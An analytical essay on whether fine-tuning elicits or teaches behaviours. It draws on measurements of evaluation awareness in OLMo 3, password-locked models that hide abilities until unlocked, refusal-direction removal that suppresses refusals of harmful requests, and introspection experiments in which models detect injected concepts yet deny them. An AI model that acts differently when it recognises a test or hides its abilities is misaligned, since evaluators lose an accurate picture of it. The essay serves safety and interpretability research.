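For many real behaviors, fine-tuning is probably partly eliciting and partly teaching, because the checkpoint has some of what the behavior requires and lacks the rest. No natural threshold in bits separates the two, so it makes more sense to report the total and compare it with the totals for a much earlier checkpoint and for a copy that researchers have deliberately taught the missing skill.

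### Counting trained parameters

A cruder way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to train only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic curve fits the results, so elicitation has no obvious end point as the number of parameters grows.

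Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters could hold 200 bits, enough for the answers to 100 four-choice questions. That is far too little for a large body of facts but plenty for a simple rule or an answer format. If the pretrained model does badly partly because it answers in the wrong format, training 100 parameters might close much of the gap just by fixing the format. Giving the pretrained model a few worked examples first would show how much of the gap is due to format.

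The number of parameters also depends on how one trains them. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The model had the same prior knowledge in every row, yet someone using supervised fine-tuning would conclude that it needed far more new information. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes a model absorb many details of the example solutions that don't help it solve problems, while a reward carries less information but a larger share of it is relevant. Each of the 13 numbers adjusts many weights at once, along directions computed from the model's own weight matrices.

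The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Another comparison in the same paper takes its baseline from earlier work. There, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises the score only to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain in the table may therefore come from the prompt or the scoring. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already store the knowledge and only need to change its style, for example by giving longer answers.

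They also find that Qwen models need roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. This could reflect a real difference in prior knowledge, since Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, but the two families also differ in architecture. The number needed also depends on the task. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), image networks of nearly the same size needed more trainable dimensions for a harder set of images.

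Parameter counts may not reflect the difference that EDL measures. Donoway and colleagues report that fine-tuning a limited set of parameters begins to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. In the four-choice example, 7.2 bits would then require 72 to 720 parameters, while 900 bits would require at most about 900. The two checkpoints could therefore need similar numbers of parameters, although one has to learn 125 times as much.

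In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compress the update after training instead of limiting it beforehand. They store the update in an adapter, a separate set of trained numbers added to a frozen model, and shrink its file as far as they can while keeping 90% of the improvement in held-out loss. For the same mathematics data, the adapter needed 0.41 bits per number for Qwen2.5-7B but 1.03 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version specialized in mathematics. If a smaller file meant more prior knowledge, we would expect the mathematics model to need fewer bits.

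The specialized model may have had less left to learn, which would mean its remaining improvement depended on finer details. The target is 90% of each model's own improvement, not a fixed level of performance. The files are also much larger than the information counts discussed so far. An adapter of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B has about 40 million numbers, so it takes about 2 megabytes even at 0.41 bits each.

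David and colleagues' other main result suggests that a fine-tuning update can contain something useful even when the run seems to fail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with explanations from other questions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%, but compressing the same adapter raised it to 82.9%.

### Testing on facts that fine-tuning could not have taught

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, offers a test that largely avoids the problem that fine-tuning can teach the model the facts being tested. Researchers split a set of removed facts, none of which implies another, into two halves, then fine-tune the model on one half and test it on the other. Learning one person's birthday gives no information about a stranger's, so if the model recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in its weights.

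Suppose a model answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 30% after. Retraining on half the facts raises accuracy on the other half to 70%. The retraining has recovered (70 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 80%, of the lost accuracy. A model that never learned the facts should get the same retraining as a control, because it may also improve somewhat by learning the question format or which answers are common.

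The same design works for an early checkpoint. Researchers can choose facts from text the model has already processed, fine-tune on some of them and test the rest. Facts that appear only later in the training data serve as the control. If accuracy rises for the held-out facts the model had already encountered but not for the later ones, the checkpoint had stored information that its earlier answers didn't show. The two groups should contain equally common kinds of facts, with answers that are equally easy to guess. A model can still fail on held-out facts it has stored, as happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, which used this design with fictional biographies.

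For skills, the closest equivalent is work on models whose abilities researchers have hidden on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trains models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations without the password is often enough to restore an ability. Demonstrations of one locked ability can also unlock others.

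However, the locked abilities may share a mechanism that hides them, in which case weakening it for one ability would also expose the others. An ordinary early checkpoint may have no such mechanism. Skills are also less independent than facts. If a model learns to remark on tests of its honesty and then also remarks on coding tests, it may have recovered an existing habit or generalized a new one. The held-out test therefore gives much stronger evidence about stored facts than about behaviors.

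### How quickly a checkpoint learns individual facts

Some facts need much less training than others in the same run. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted its identifier as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. A lucky guess is unlikely because the identifiers are long numbers from a catalog of almost 19,000 entries.

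| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average passes over the data before the first correct answer | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Share learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Terms with at least 10% correct samples took an average of 1.0 pass to learn, compared with 3.4 for those with fewer. At any point in training, a term with latent knowledge was on average 2.7 times as likely to be learned next as one without it. This estimate adjusts for how often the terms and identifiers appear in medical articles and for the number of diseases linked to each term. These are only rough measures of what Llama saw in pretraining, but adjusting for them makes it less likely that latent terms were learned faster just because they were common.

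The percentages imply that the latent group had only about 60 terms. Some of these may be among the 22 that the model already answered correctly before fine-tuning, which would exaggerate the difference. The other group surely includes some latent facts too, since getting no correct answer in 50 samples is consistent with a success rate of almost 6%.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also fine-tuned the model on 400 gene-related terms and tested it on another 400. Of the 379 held-out terms that the model initially got wrong, 5.8% became correct at some point during training, more often when there was latent knowledge. Since knowing one term's identifier is little help in predicting another's, this resembles the test from unlearning research. But they checked the answers after each of 20 passes, so an unstable answer had many chances to be counted as correct. Fine-tuning on shuffled identifiers would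 show how often that happens without any useful training. Fine-tuning also made the model lose some held-out identifiers it had known, so the test can miss knowledge that was there at the start.

Learning speed is weaker evidence of prior knowledge when researchers measure it on the training examples. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) describes a model that was fine-tuned on science exam questions and seemed to memorize examples after seeing them once. A model can therefore learn a fact quickly even if it had no trace of it before. Comparing facts within one run is more informative, because every fact gets the same training and only the prior knowledge is supposed to differ.

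### What else changes the number of bits

EDL depends on both the checkpoint and the training procedure. If a lower learning rate makes the fast learner in the four-choice example need 40 examples instead of 4, its total rises from 7 bits to 72, although its prior knowledge is the same. Learning rates can also affect some checkpoints more than others. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), a small learning rate was enough for good performance when pretraining had included a strongly relevant capability.

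Donoway and colleagues advise using the same algorithm in every comparison. But a learning rate may suit one checkpoint and not another, so it's worth trying several for each. If one checkpoint needs fewer bits at every reasonable learning rate, the choice of rate probably doesn't explain the difference.

Batch size sets a minimum EDL that doesn't reflect the checkpoint's knowledge. Models usually train on a batch of examples at once, and EDL counts the loss on the whole batch before the update. With 32 examples per batch, even a checkpoint that could learn the task from one example would score 32 × 1.8, or about 58 bits. Small batches are therefore important at the start of fine-tuning, where most of the difference between checkpoints arises.

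The EDL of a single run also depends on the order of the examples, since the run may happen to begin with unusually helpful ones. Random orders give the same EDL on average. Repeating the run with several orders shows how much EDL varies, and using the same orders for each checkpoint makes the comparison fairer.

Even then, the absolute number of bits is uncertain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) finds that this way of counting typically gives totals several times larger than another coding scheme does. An error of that size would still leave a clear difference between 7 and 900 bits, but a difference between 7 and 20 would be hard to interpret unless the procedures were nearly identical.

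The result is hardest to interpret when the behavior is easy to teach to any checkpoint. Suppose every response in the fine-tuning data begins with "This looks like a test". The model only has to learn to write the same sentence every time, which takes very few bits and doesn't require a concept of testing. Low EDL would then be no evidence that the checkpoint could already recognize tests.

The data should therefore include ordinary user messages that the model answers without the remark, and researchers should count only the tokens that show whether the model takes a prompt to be a test. If half the prompts are tests, a checkpoint that can't tell them apart incurs a loss of about 1 bit for each of those decisions. The total loss may still be small if all the tests share an obvious feature, such as numbered answer options, that the checkpoint can quickly learn to use. Matching the two sets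 of prompts in format and topic removes the easiest shortcuts.

A further check is to fine-tune a much earlier checkpoint on the same data. If it needs 900 bits to reach the accuracy that the base model reaches with 7, the rule isn't equally easy for every checkpoint to learn. The earlier checkpoint may just be worse at language, so both should also be fine-tuned on an unrelated distinction of similar difficulty, such as whether a message comes from a teacher or a student. If the base model's advantage is much larger for recognizing tests than for this distinction, it probably learned something between the two checkpoints that helps it recognize tests.

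## Worked case: evaluation awareness, refusal and introspection before and after post-training

Base models hardly show certain dispositions, such as recognizing when they are being tested, refusing harmful requests and reporting on their own internal states, so people credit these to post-training. Researchers have compared base models with later checkpoints on all three, though seldom with the full set of tests.

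### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

Heidari and colleagues probed OLMo 3, graded its answers and steered it at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the base model and the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They tested the direction from their sixteen prompt pairs on 100 prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark in the opening case, and 100 real user messages to a chatbot. The score is the chance that the direction ranks a random MASK prompt as more test-like than a random user message, so guessing gives 0.5.

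At the best layer, the final models score above 0.7, while random directions stay near 0.5 at every layer. The base models already score better than chance. Scores rise clearly after supervised fine-tuning and then stay at about the same level.

The directions changed in a similar way. The cosine similarity between the directions of any two post-trained checkpoints is at least 0.998, but between the base model's direction and theirs it is only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Random directions in spaces this large would have a similarity near zero, so the base model already has a rough version of the final direction. However, every direction comes from the same sixteen pairs, whose prompts differ in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". Part of the similarity may be there only because fine-tuning barely changed how the model represents those words.

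The improvement after supervised fine-tuning may also have little to do with tests. Heidari and colleagues put each prompt in a chat template and read the activations at its last token. A fine-tuned model is about to write its answer there, whereas little in a base model's training would lead it to gather information about the prompt at that point. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar jump in OLMo 2 7B for an unrelated property that the model had to track within its prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then leveled off. Probing OLMo 3 for an unrelated property at the same token would show how much of its improvement is specific to tests.

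Remarks about tests became more common after the same stage. Besides the sampled answers from the opening case, which could be up to 1,024 tokens long, Heidari and colleagues graded a single answer of up to 2,048 tokens to each prompt, for which the model always took the most likely next token. The table gives the percentage of answers with any sign of recognizing a test:

| Checkpoint | 7B, sampled | 7B, single answer | 32B, sampled | 32B, single answer |
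|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The rise after supervised fine-tuning is large in every column. The effects of the later stages depend on the sampling. In the smaller model, for example, DPO seems to reduce the remarks in the sampled answers but not in the single answers.

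Clear signs of test recognition became rarer at later checkpoints, if anything. The grader marked 16 of the 3,000 answers sampled from the 32-billion-parameter base model as explicitly recognizing a test or adapting to one, compared with two to four at each later checkpoint. These numbers are small. In some of the 16 answers, the base model may also have been continuing a text about a test rather than commenting on its own situation, and reading them would settle whether it was.

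The rates also depend heavily on the grader. Heidari and colleagues graded the sampled answers again on a scale from 0 to 100, without telling the grader to choose the lower grade when in doubt. The share of answers scoring above zero rose from 14.9% in the larger base model to 63.9% after supervised fine-tuning. They then read 80 answers, from final OLMo and Qwen models, that scored at least 75 on the new scale and zero on the old one. Only four mentioned being evaluated. Most of the new grader's positives were answers where the model reasoned about its role or its instructions, so the higher rates are poor evidence of evaluation awareness.

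### Whether the probe reads awareness or prompt style

MASK prompts differ from user messages in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think their direction is unlikely to capture these differences, because the two prompts in each of the sixteen pairs match on all three. But a direction derived from matched pairs can still correlate with style in other prompts.

One of their own results suggests that it sometimes does. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, they averaged the direction's values over all the tokens of a prompt. In the middle and late layers, these averages separated MASK prompts from user messages with a score of about 0.3, so the benchmark prompts looked less test-like than the user messages. A cutoff chosen on two other benchmarks then did worse than chance on MASK. A representation of being tested should put all three benchmarks on the same side. Some layers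 of the OLMo models also score below 0.5.

If the direction tracked awareness, the prompts it ranked as most test-like should also draw the most remarks. The correlation between ranking and remarks was at most about 0.05 in the OLMo base models and 0.15 in the final ones. For most of the six final models in the study, random directions did about as well. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the probe and the remarks track different signals. But remarks are so rare that even a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only about 0.16 in the larger base model and 0.41 in the final one. The low correlation is therefore informative only for the final model.

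In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used a behavioral signal to identify which prompts a Qwen model took to be tests. Ten linear probes, including one from the same sixteen pairs, and two other kinds of readout did not reliably predict that signal. A readout that separates benchmark prompts from user messages therefore does not necessarily show which prompts a model takes to be tests.

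Steering gives somewhat better evidence. Steering the final 7-billion-parameter model toward the "test" side raised its average grade by up to about 0.7 on the 0-to-3 scale, and steering the larger model raised its grade by about 0.2. Steering equally strongly in the opposite direction had smaller effects, which suggests that the direction matters. Random directions would have been a better control, since the strongest steering vectors were as large as the average activation.

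The base models also responded to steering, but the most effective layers were scattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect was concentrated in fewer layers, which stayed the same through the later stages. Steering became more effective at every stage in the smaller model, but among the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints the base model responded most. The study's abstract omits this exception and describes an increase at every stage.

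These results suggest that the base model probably has at least some of what the behavior needs. Its occasional explicit remarks and its response to steering are consistent with a behavior it can produce but rarely does. The results don't establish that the probe detects a concept of being tested, and imitation of the fine-tuning data could still explain the higher rate after fine-tuning.

The effect of DPO is harder to explain. Remarks became much rarer after DPO in Bharadwaj and Kirk's tests. To find out why, they looked at 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the supervised fine-tuning and DPO data. Remarks appear in 8% of the responses that DPO favors and 1.6% of those it disfavors, compared with the 21% in the fine-tuning data. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned to make fewer remarks because they are less common in the favored responses than in the fine-tuning data.

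A commenter on Bharadwaj and Kirk's post objects that DPO trains on the difference between the two responses, so it should favor remarks even if few of the preferred responses contain them. I think this is correct, but a large Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a very small one wrote the others, so they differ in many other ways, and learning one of those differences could have made remarks less common. During reinforcement learning, the average rate of remarks rose by about half between steps 50 and 2,300. Because the model then trains on its own responses, the increase is also consistent with the behavior having become rare but still being available.

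### Facts, truthfulness and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with post-trained ones on several properties. Their main comparison uses three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model and a supervised fine-tuned model from Tulu 3, another developer's project. The last two were trained separately from the same base model, so comparing them can't show what changed between two stages of one training run.

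To find where the models store facts, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into the model's run on the false one, one token and layer at a time, and measured how much more likely the answer "TRUE" became. The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. The researchers had set all values in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive.

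Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained models nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed, a difference the maps didn't show. Post-training seems to have kept the base model's representations usable and added some that the base model can't use.

For truthfulness, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A probe using the base model's direction was about as accurate on the Instruct model's activations as the Instruct model's own probe. Across six datasets, the difference ranged from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. They also steered with both directions and measured the effect as

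effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" for false statements. An effect of 1 would make the model completely certain that they are true. Du and colleagues used a similar formula for turning true statements false. The Instruct model's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90.

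On this evidence, the base model already represents whether simple statements are true and uses that representation in its answers. If post-training makes a model more truthful, it probably does so mainly by changing what the model does with this information. However, Du and colleagues took the activations at the last token of a prompt with four worked examples, where the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction they found may partly represent the next word. Steering the models' ordinary answers with the same direction would show whether it has an effect outside this format.

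The results for confidence are less informative. Post-trained models are often overconfident compared with their base models. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain without changing which word it ranks first. In each model's last layer, they selected ten neurons with large output weights that affect all words almost equally. The base and post-trained models shared most of these neurons, with similar weights, so they concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because they didn't compare activations, and post-training could change confidence by making the same neurons more active. The experiment doesn't show which state the base model was in.

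### Refusal and harmfulness

Refusal directions transferred much less well than truthfulness directions. Du and colleagues computed them from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed a direction to reduce refusals of harmful requests, or added it to produce refusals of harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that opened with a phrase such as "I can't", for 100 test prompts of each kind:

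| Requests and intervention | Base model | Tulu fine-tuned model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none | 21 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17 | 79 | 1 |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 17 | 99 | 95 |
| Harmless, none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59 | 85 | 8 |

The base model refused 21% of harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, so it already had a weak, selective tendency to refuse. Adding its own refusal direction made it refuse most harmless requests, which is consistent with refusal being available but rare. Removing the direction had a small effect that could easily be chance with 100 prompts.

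Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction generally doesn't transfer to post-trained models. The Instruct results clearly support this. But in the Tulu model, adding the base direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. Removing the base direction had no effect, but removing Tulu's own direction had little effect either, so the removal result is weak evidence that Tulu and the base model refuse in different ways.

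Du and colleagues also cite work in which a refusal direction from a post-trained model did make its base model refuse. So the base model's later layers can already turn a suitable signal into a refusal. Post-training seems to have strengthened that signal and, at least in the Instruct model, changed its direction.

Maruyama and Pace tracked activation directions for harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Their report is exploratory, and LessWrong's automated screening rejected it, so the findings need replication.

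These directions separated the two kinds of requests with scores above 0.9 even in the untrained network. When a language model rewrote the test requests with different vocabulary, scores at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Another test set replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their structure. On that set, scores were little better than chance in the untrained network and rose during training, so the early success had come mostly from words and formatting.

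Maruyama and Pace then steered the final Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints. Without steering, it refused about 32% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless requests. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or, after rescaling, failed to control refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way. Directions from post-trained checkpoints worked much better, and adding them could make the model refuse almost every request. Subtracting directions reduced refusals only a little, so refusal must depend on more than these directions.

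The modest effect of late pretraining directions shows how well the final model responds to the base model's direction. It doesn't show that the base model makes little use of harmfulness, which one would have to test by steering the base model itself. The researchers also chose the layer where the Instruct model's direction worked best, and an earlier checkpoint may represent harmfulness better at another layer.

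### Detecting an inserted concept

The evidence that post-training creates something new is stronger for introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report on a concept inserted into their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting direction to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

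A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect an inserted concept before mentioning it, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials without an insertion. The base models often did, and none had a success rate higher than its false positive rate.

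That score doesn't fully establish that base models fail to detect insertions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model outputs "yes" in 60% of trials with an insertion and 40% of trials without one, but names the right concept in only 10% of trials with an insertion. Its score would be 10 − 40 = −30 percentage points, even though inserting a concept made it output "yes" more often.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures detection separately from naming. At every insertion strength except the highest, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model claimed a detection in 39.5–41.7% of trials with an insertion, compared with 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers showed no sign of detection. The base model's prompts were plain text, with "User:" or "Assistant:" before each turn. The post-trained model could still detect insertions with plain-text prompts, though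 less often, so the format probably doesn't explain the base model's failure.

The role the prompt assigned mattered more. When the post-trained model wrote a story about an AI, or a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, it also began to claim detections when there was nothing to detect. A base model may likewise treat the original question as part of a dialogue in which a character could plausibly say yes.

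### Which stage made detection possible

The same paper tests OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model often claimed detections that were false. After DPO, false positives fell to about zero, and the model detected some real insertions. The researchers also gave small adapters a single pass over 5,000 preference pairs, changing one part of the training at a time:

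| Checkpoint or training | Detection rate minus false positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint | +14.4 |
| DPO on the base model | +8.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses only | −13.5 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
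| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

DPO helps even without supervised fine-tuning before it, but training the model to imitate the preferred responses doesn't. Removing any one subject area from the preference data made little difference. The data are ordinary preference pairs, so the model probably didn't learn about inserted concepts from their content.

A possible explanation is that DPO mainly changed the default answer. If inserting any direction makes a model more likely to say "yes", the effect would be hard to see in a model that already says yes at random. After DPO had taught the model to say no by default, the same effect would look like detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an insertion made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say yes whatever the question was. Trials without an insertion can't reveal this bias, because the insertion causes it. The right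 control is to insert a concept and ask an unrelated question whose answer is no. Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives further evidence against the explanation that inserting a concept simply pushes Gemma toward answering "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model could detect and inserted the difference between them, in both directions. A fixed push toward "yes" should work in at most one direction, but the model claimed a detection in both directions for 23.3% of pairs. Asking the OLMo checkpoints unrelated questions would show whether a push toward "yes" explains their answers.

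The paper also describes part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features, which it calls gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing is inserted. Hundreds of thousands of other features each respond to changes along particular directions, and together they suppress the gates. Restoring the gates to their normal activity during an insertion lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the main gate responded much more weakly to insertions. The researchers take this as a sign that post-training developed the mechanism instead of just bringing out an existing one.

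I find this plausible, but the researchers identified the gates in the post-trained model, so the comparison could miss a different mechanism in the base model. The clearest conclusion is that the base model doesn't connect the inserted information to its answer. The information is certainly in the activations, because the researchers put it there. The base model is therefore a good example of a checkpoint with readable but unused information, at least for this answer, and post-training apparently built some of the missing connection.

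Post-training alone isn't always enough for a model to detect an inserted concept. An attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on the post-trained Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had no successes in 400 trials. With weak insertions, the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and with strong ones it named the concept in garbled text. The attempt tested only two concepts and used reduced-precision weights, so it doesn't rule out that the model can sometimes detect an insertion.

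### Internal detection and verbal denial

A post-trained model may also detect an inserted concept internally and yet deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one part of a conversation and asked the model about them later. By default, it denied any insertion. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activations to show which words they favor. They found clear signs of detection in intermediate layers, but these signs weakened in the final layers.

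Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted, an improvement that a general tendency to say yes can't explain. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a maximum of about 3.17.

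Refusal training may contribute to the denials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the refusal direction from post-trained Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. Training a single vector to produce correct reports raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, with no false positives. The behavior therefore seems to be available but suppressed in these post-trained models. Their base model seems to lack part of the mechanism, so post-training can apparently both build a behavior and suppress most of it.

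The trained vector is weaker evidence than the other two results, because the training may have created the ability. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also asks whether a model that succeeds at detection represents its own state or is only sensitive to something irregular in its activations and reports that. A model that says yes when a concept has been inserted could be doing either.

An internal state can affect a model's behavior without being reportable. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inserting a pain state that changed a model's behavior and remained readable at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error. Without such training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

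Applying the logit lens to the OLMo 3.1 checkpoints would help locate the change. If the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint already shows signs of detection in its intermediate layers, and those signs are absent when the question is unrelated, then DPO mostly allowed an existing signal to affect the answer. If the signs first appear after DPO, then DPO probably built more of the mechanism.

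## Worked case: whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises models' scores on mathematics and code, often by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model abilities it lacked or makes existing ones more reliable. If a checkpoint fails a problem before this training, it may lack the ability to solve it, or it may have the ability but rarely use it.

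The dispute took its present form in 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after training. According to Yang's summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trained models were ahead at pass@1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the hundreds. On AIME 2024 (a US school mathematics contest) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems), only 0–1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not the base model, with up to 1,024 samples each. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mainly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. In the same year, Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* that much longer training does let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

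### Problems the earlier checkpoint could already solve

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that training had apparently fixed. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got them wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and the trained model got them right. But when the untrained model was sampled 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. It was right in 23.5% of individual samples and solved 60% of the problems within four samples, which is far too often for lucky guesses.

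But the choice of problems made this result likely. GSM8K is fairly easy for a model specialized in mathematics, and a problem it solves about one time in four is already within its reach. These 29 problems can't show what training does for problems that the earlier checkpoint never solves.

Much of the early gain in a related model came from learning the answer format. Du, Tang and colleagues' reward required the answer to be in special tags or a box. After a short training run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy with the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but its accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Worked examples can provide some of the same benefit without training. In another comparison, they raised the untrained model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they produced only about a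 third of the gain that training did.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports the same crossover as Yue and colleagues in a Qwen3-14B model after 200 training steps. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. But the test had only 30 problems, so pass@64 fell by just one problem. Two runs of the same checkpoint could easily differ by that amount, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The ten problems that the earlier checkpoint failed stayed unsolved, but with so few problems, the 95% upper bound still allows for training to make up to 26% of such problems solvable. Verma canceled a planned longer run because of this result, so the study doesn't test what long training would do.

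In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the models' internal states to predict the right answer before the model had written anything. They used true-false and multiple-choice versions of logic puzzles, deductions, mathematics problems and factual questions. In 10 of 16 test sets, the probe was more accurate than the written answers. Across seven Qwen2.5-7B models, the probe on the best later model was less than 5 points more accurate than the probe on the base model in 13 of the 16 sets, while the accuracy of written answers improved by 11 to 54 points.

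That is weaker evidence for elicitation than it seems, because in four of the sets the base model's probe already scored 100% and could not improve. On the mathematics sets, which matter most here, probe accuracy rose by 11 and 12 points. Most of the later models had also been trained on example solutions, and only one showed the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

A probe applied before a model starts writing can't measure what the model works out as it writes. The probe's initial reading had little relation to whether the written answer was correct, while its reading after the reasoning was much more closely related. When Zhang, Li and colleagues gave the base model reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, its probe accuracy also improved. The base model may be able to follow good reasoning that it wouldn't produce, but a probe might also succeed because the supplied text contains the answer.

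### A few hundred borrowed tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find the individual token choices behind the gain. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a model trained from it side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model generated the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers substituted the trained model's token.

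| How the answer was written | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to insert "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. However, the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 tokens from the trained model, enough to guide a solution from beginning to end. The trained model also determined where to intervene and what to supply, as in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment with trained vectors. The result shows where the gain arises, but it doesn't establish that the base model could already make those choices.

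Power sampling tests more directly whether training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. It samples from the base model alone, favoring whole answers that have high probability under that model. Across three pairs of models, it recovered 18–27% of the gain from training on MATH-500 but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The sampler may be partly responsible for the AIME result, since the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

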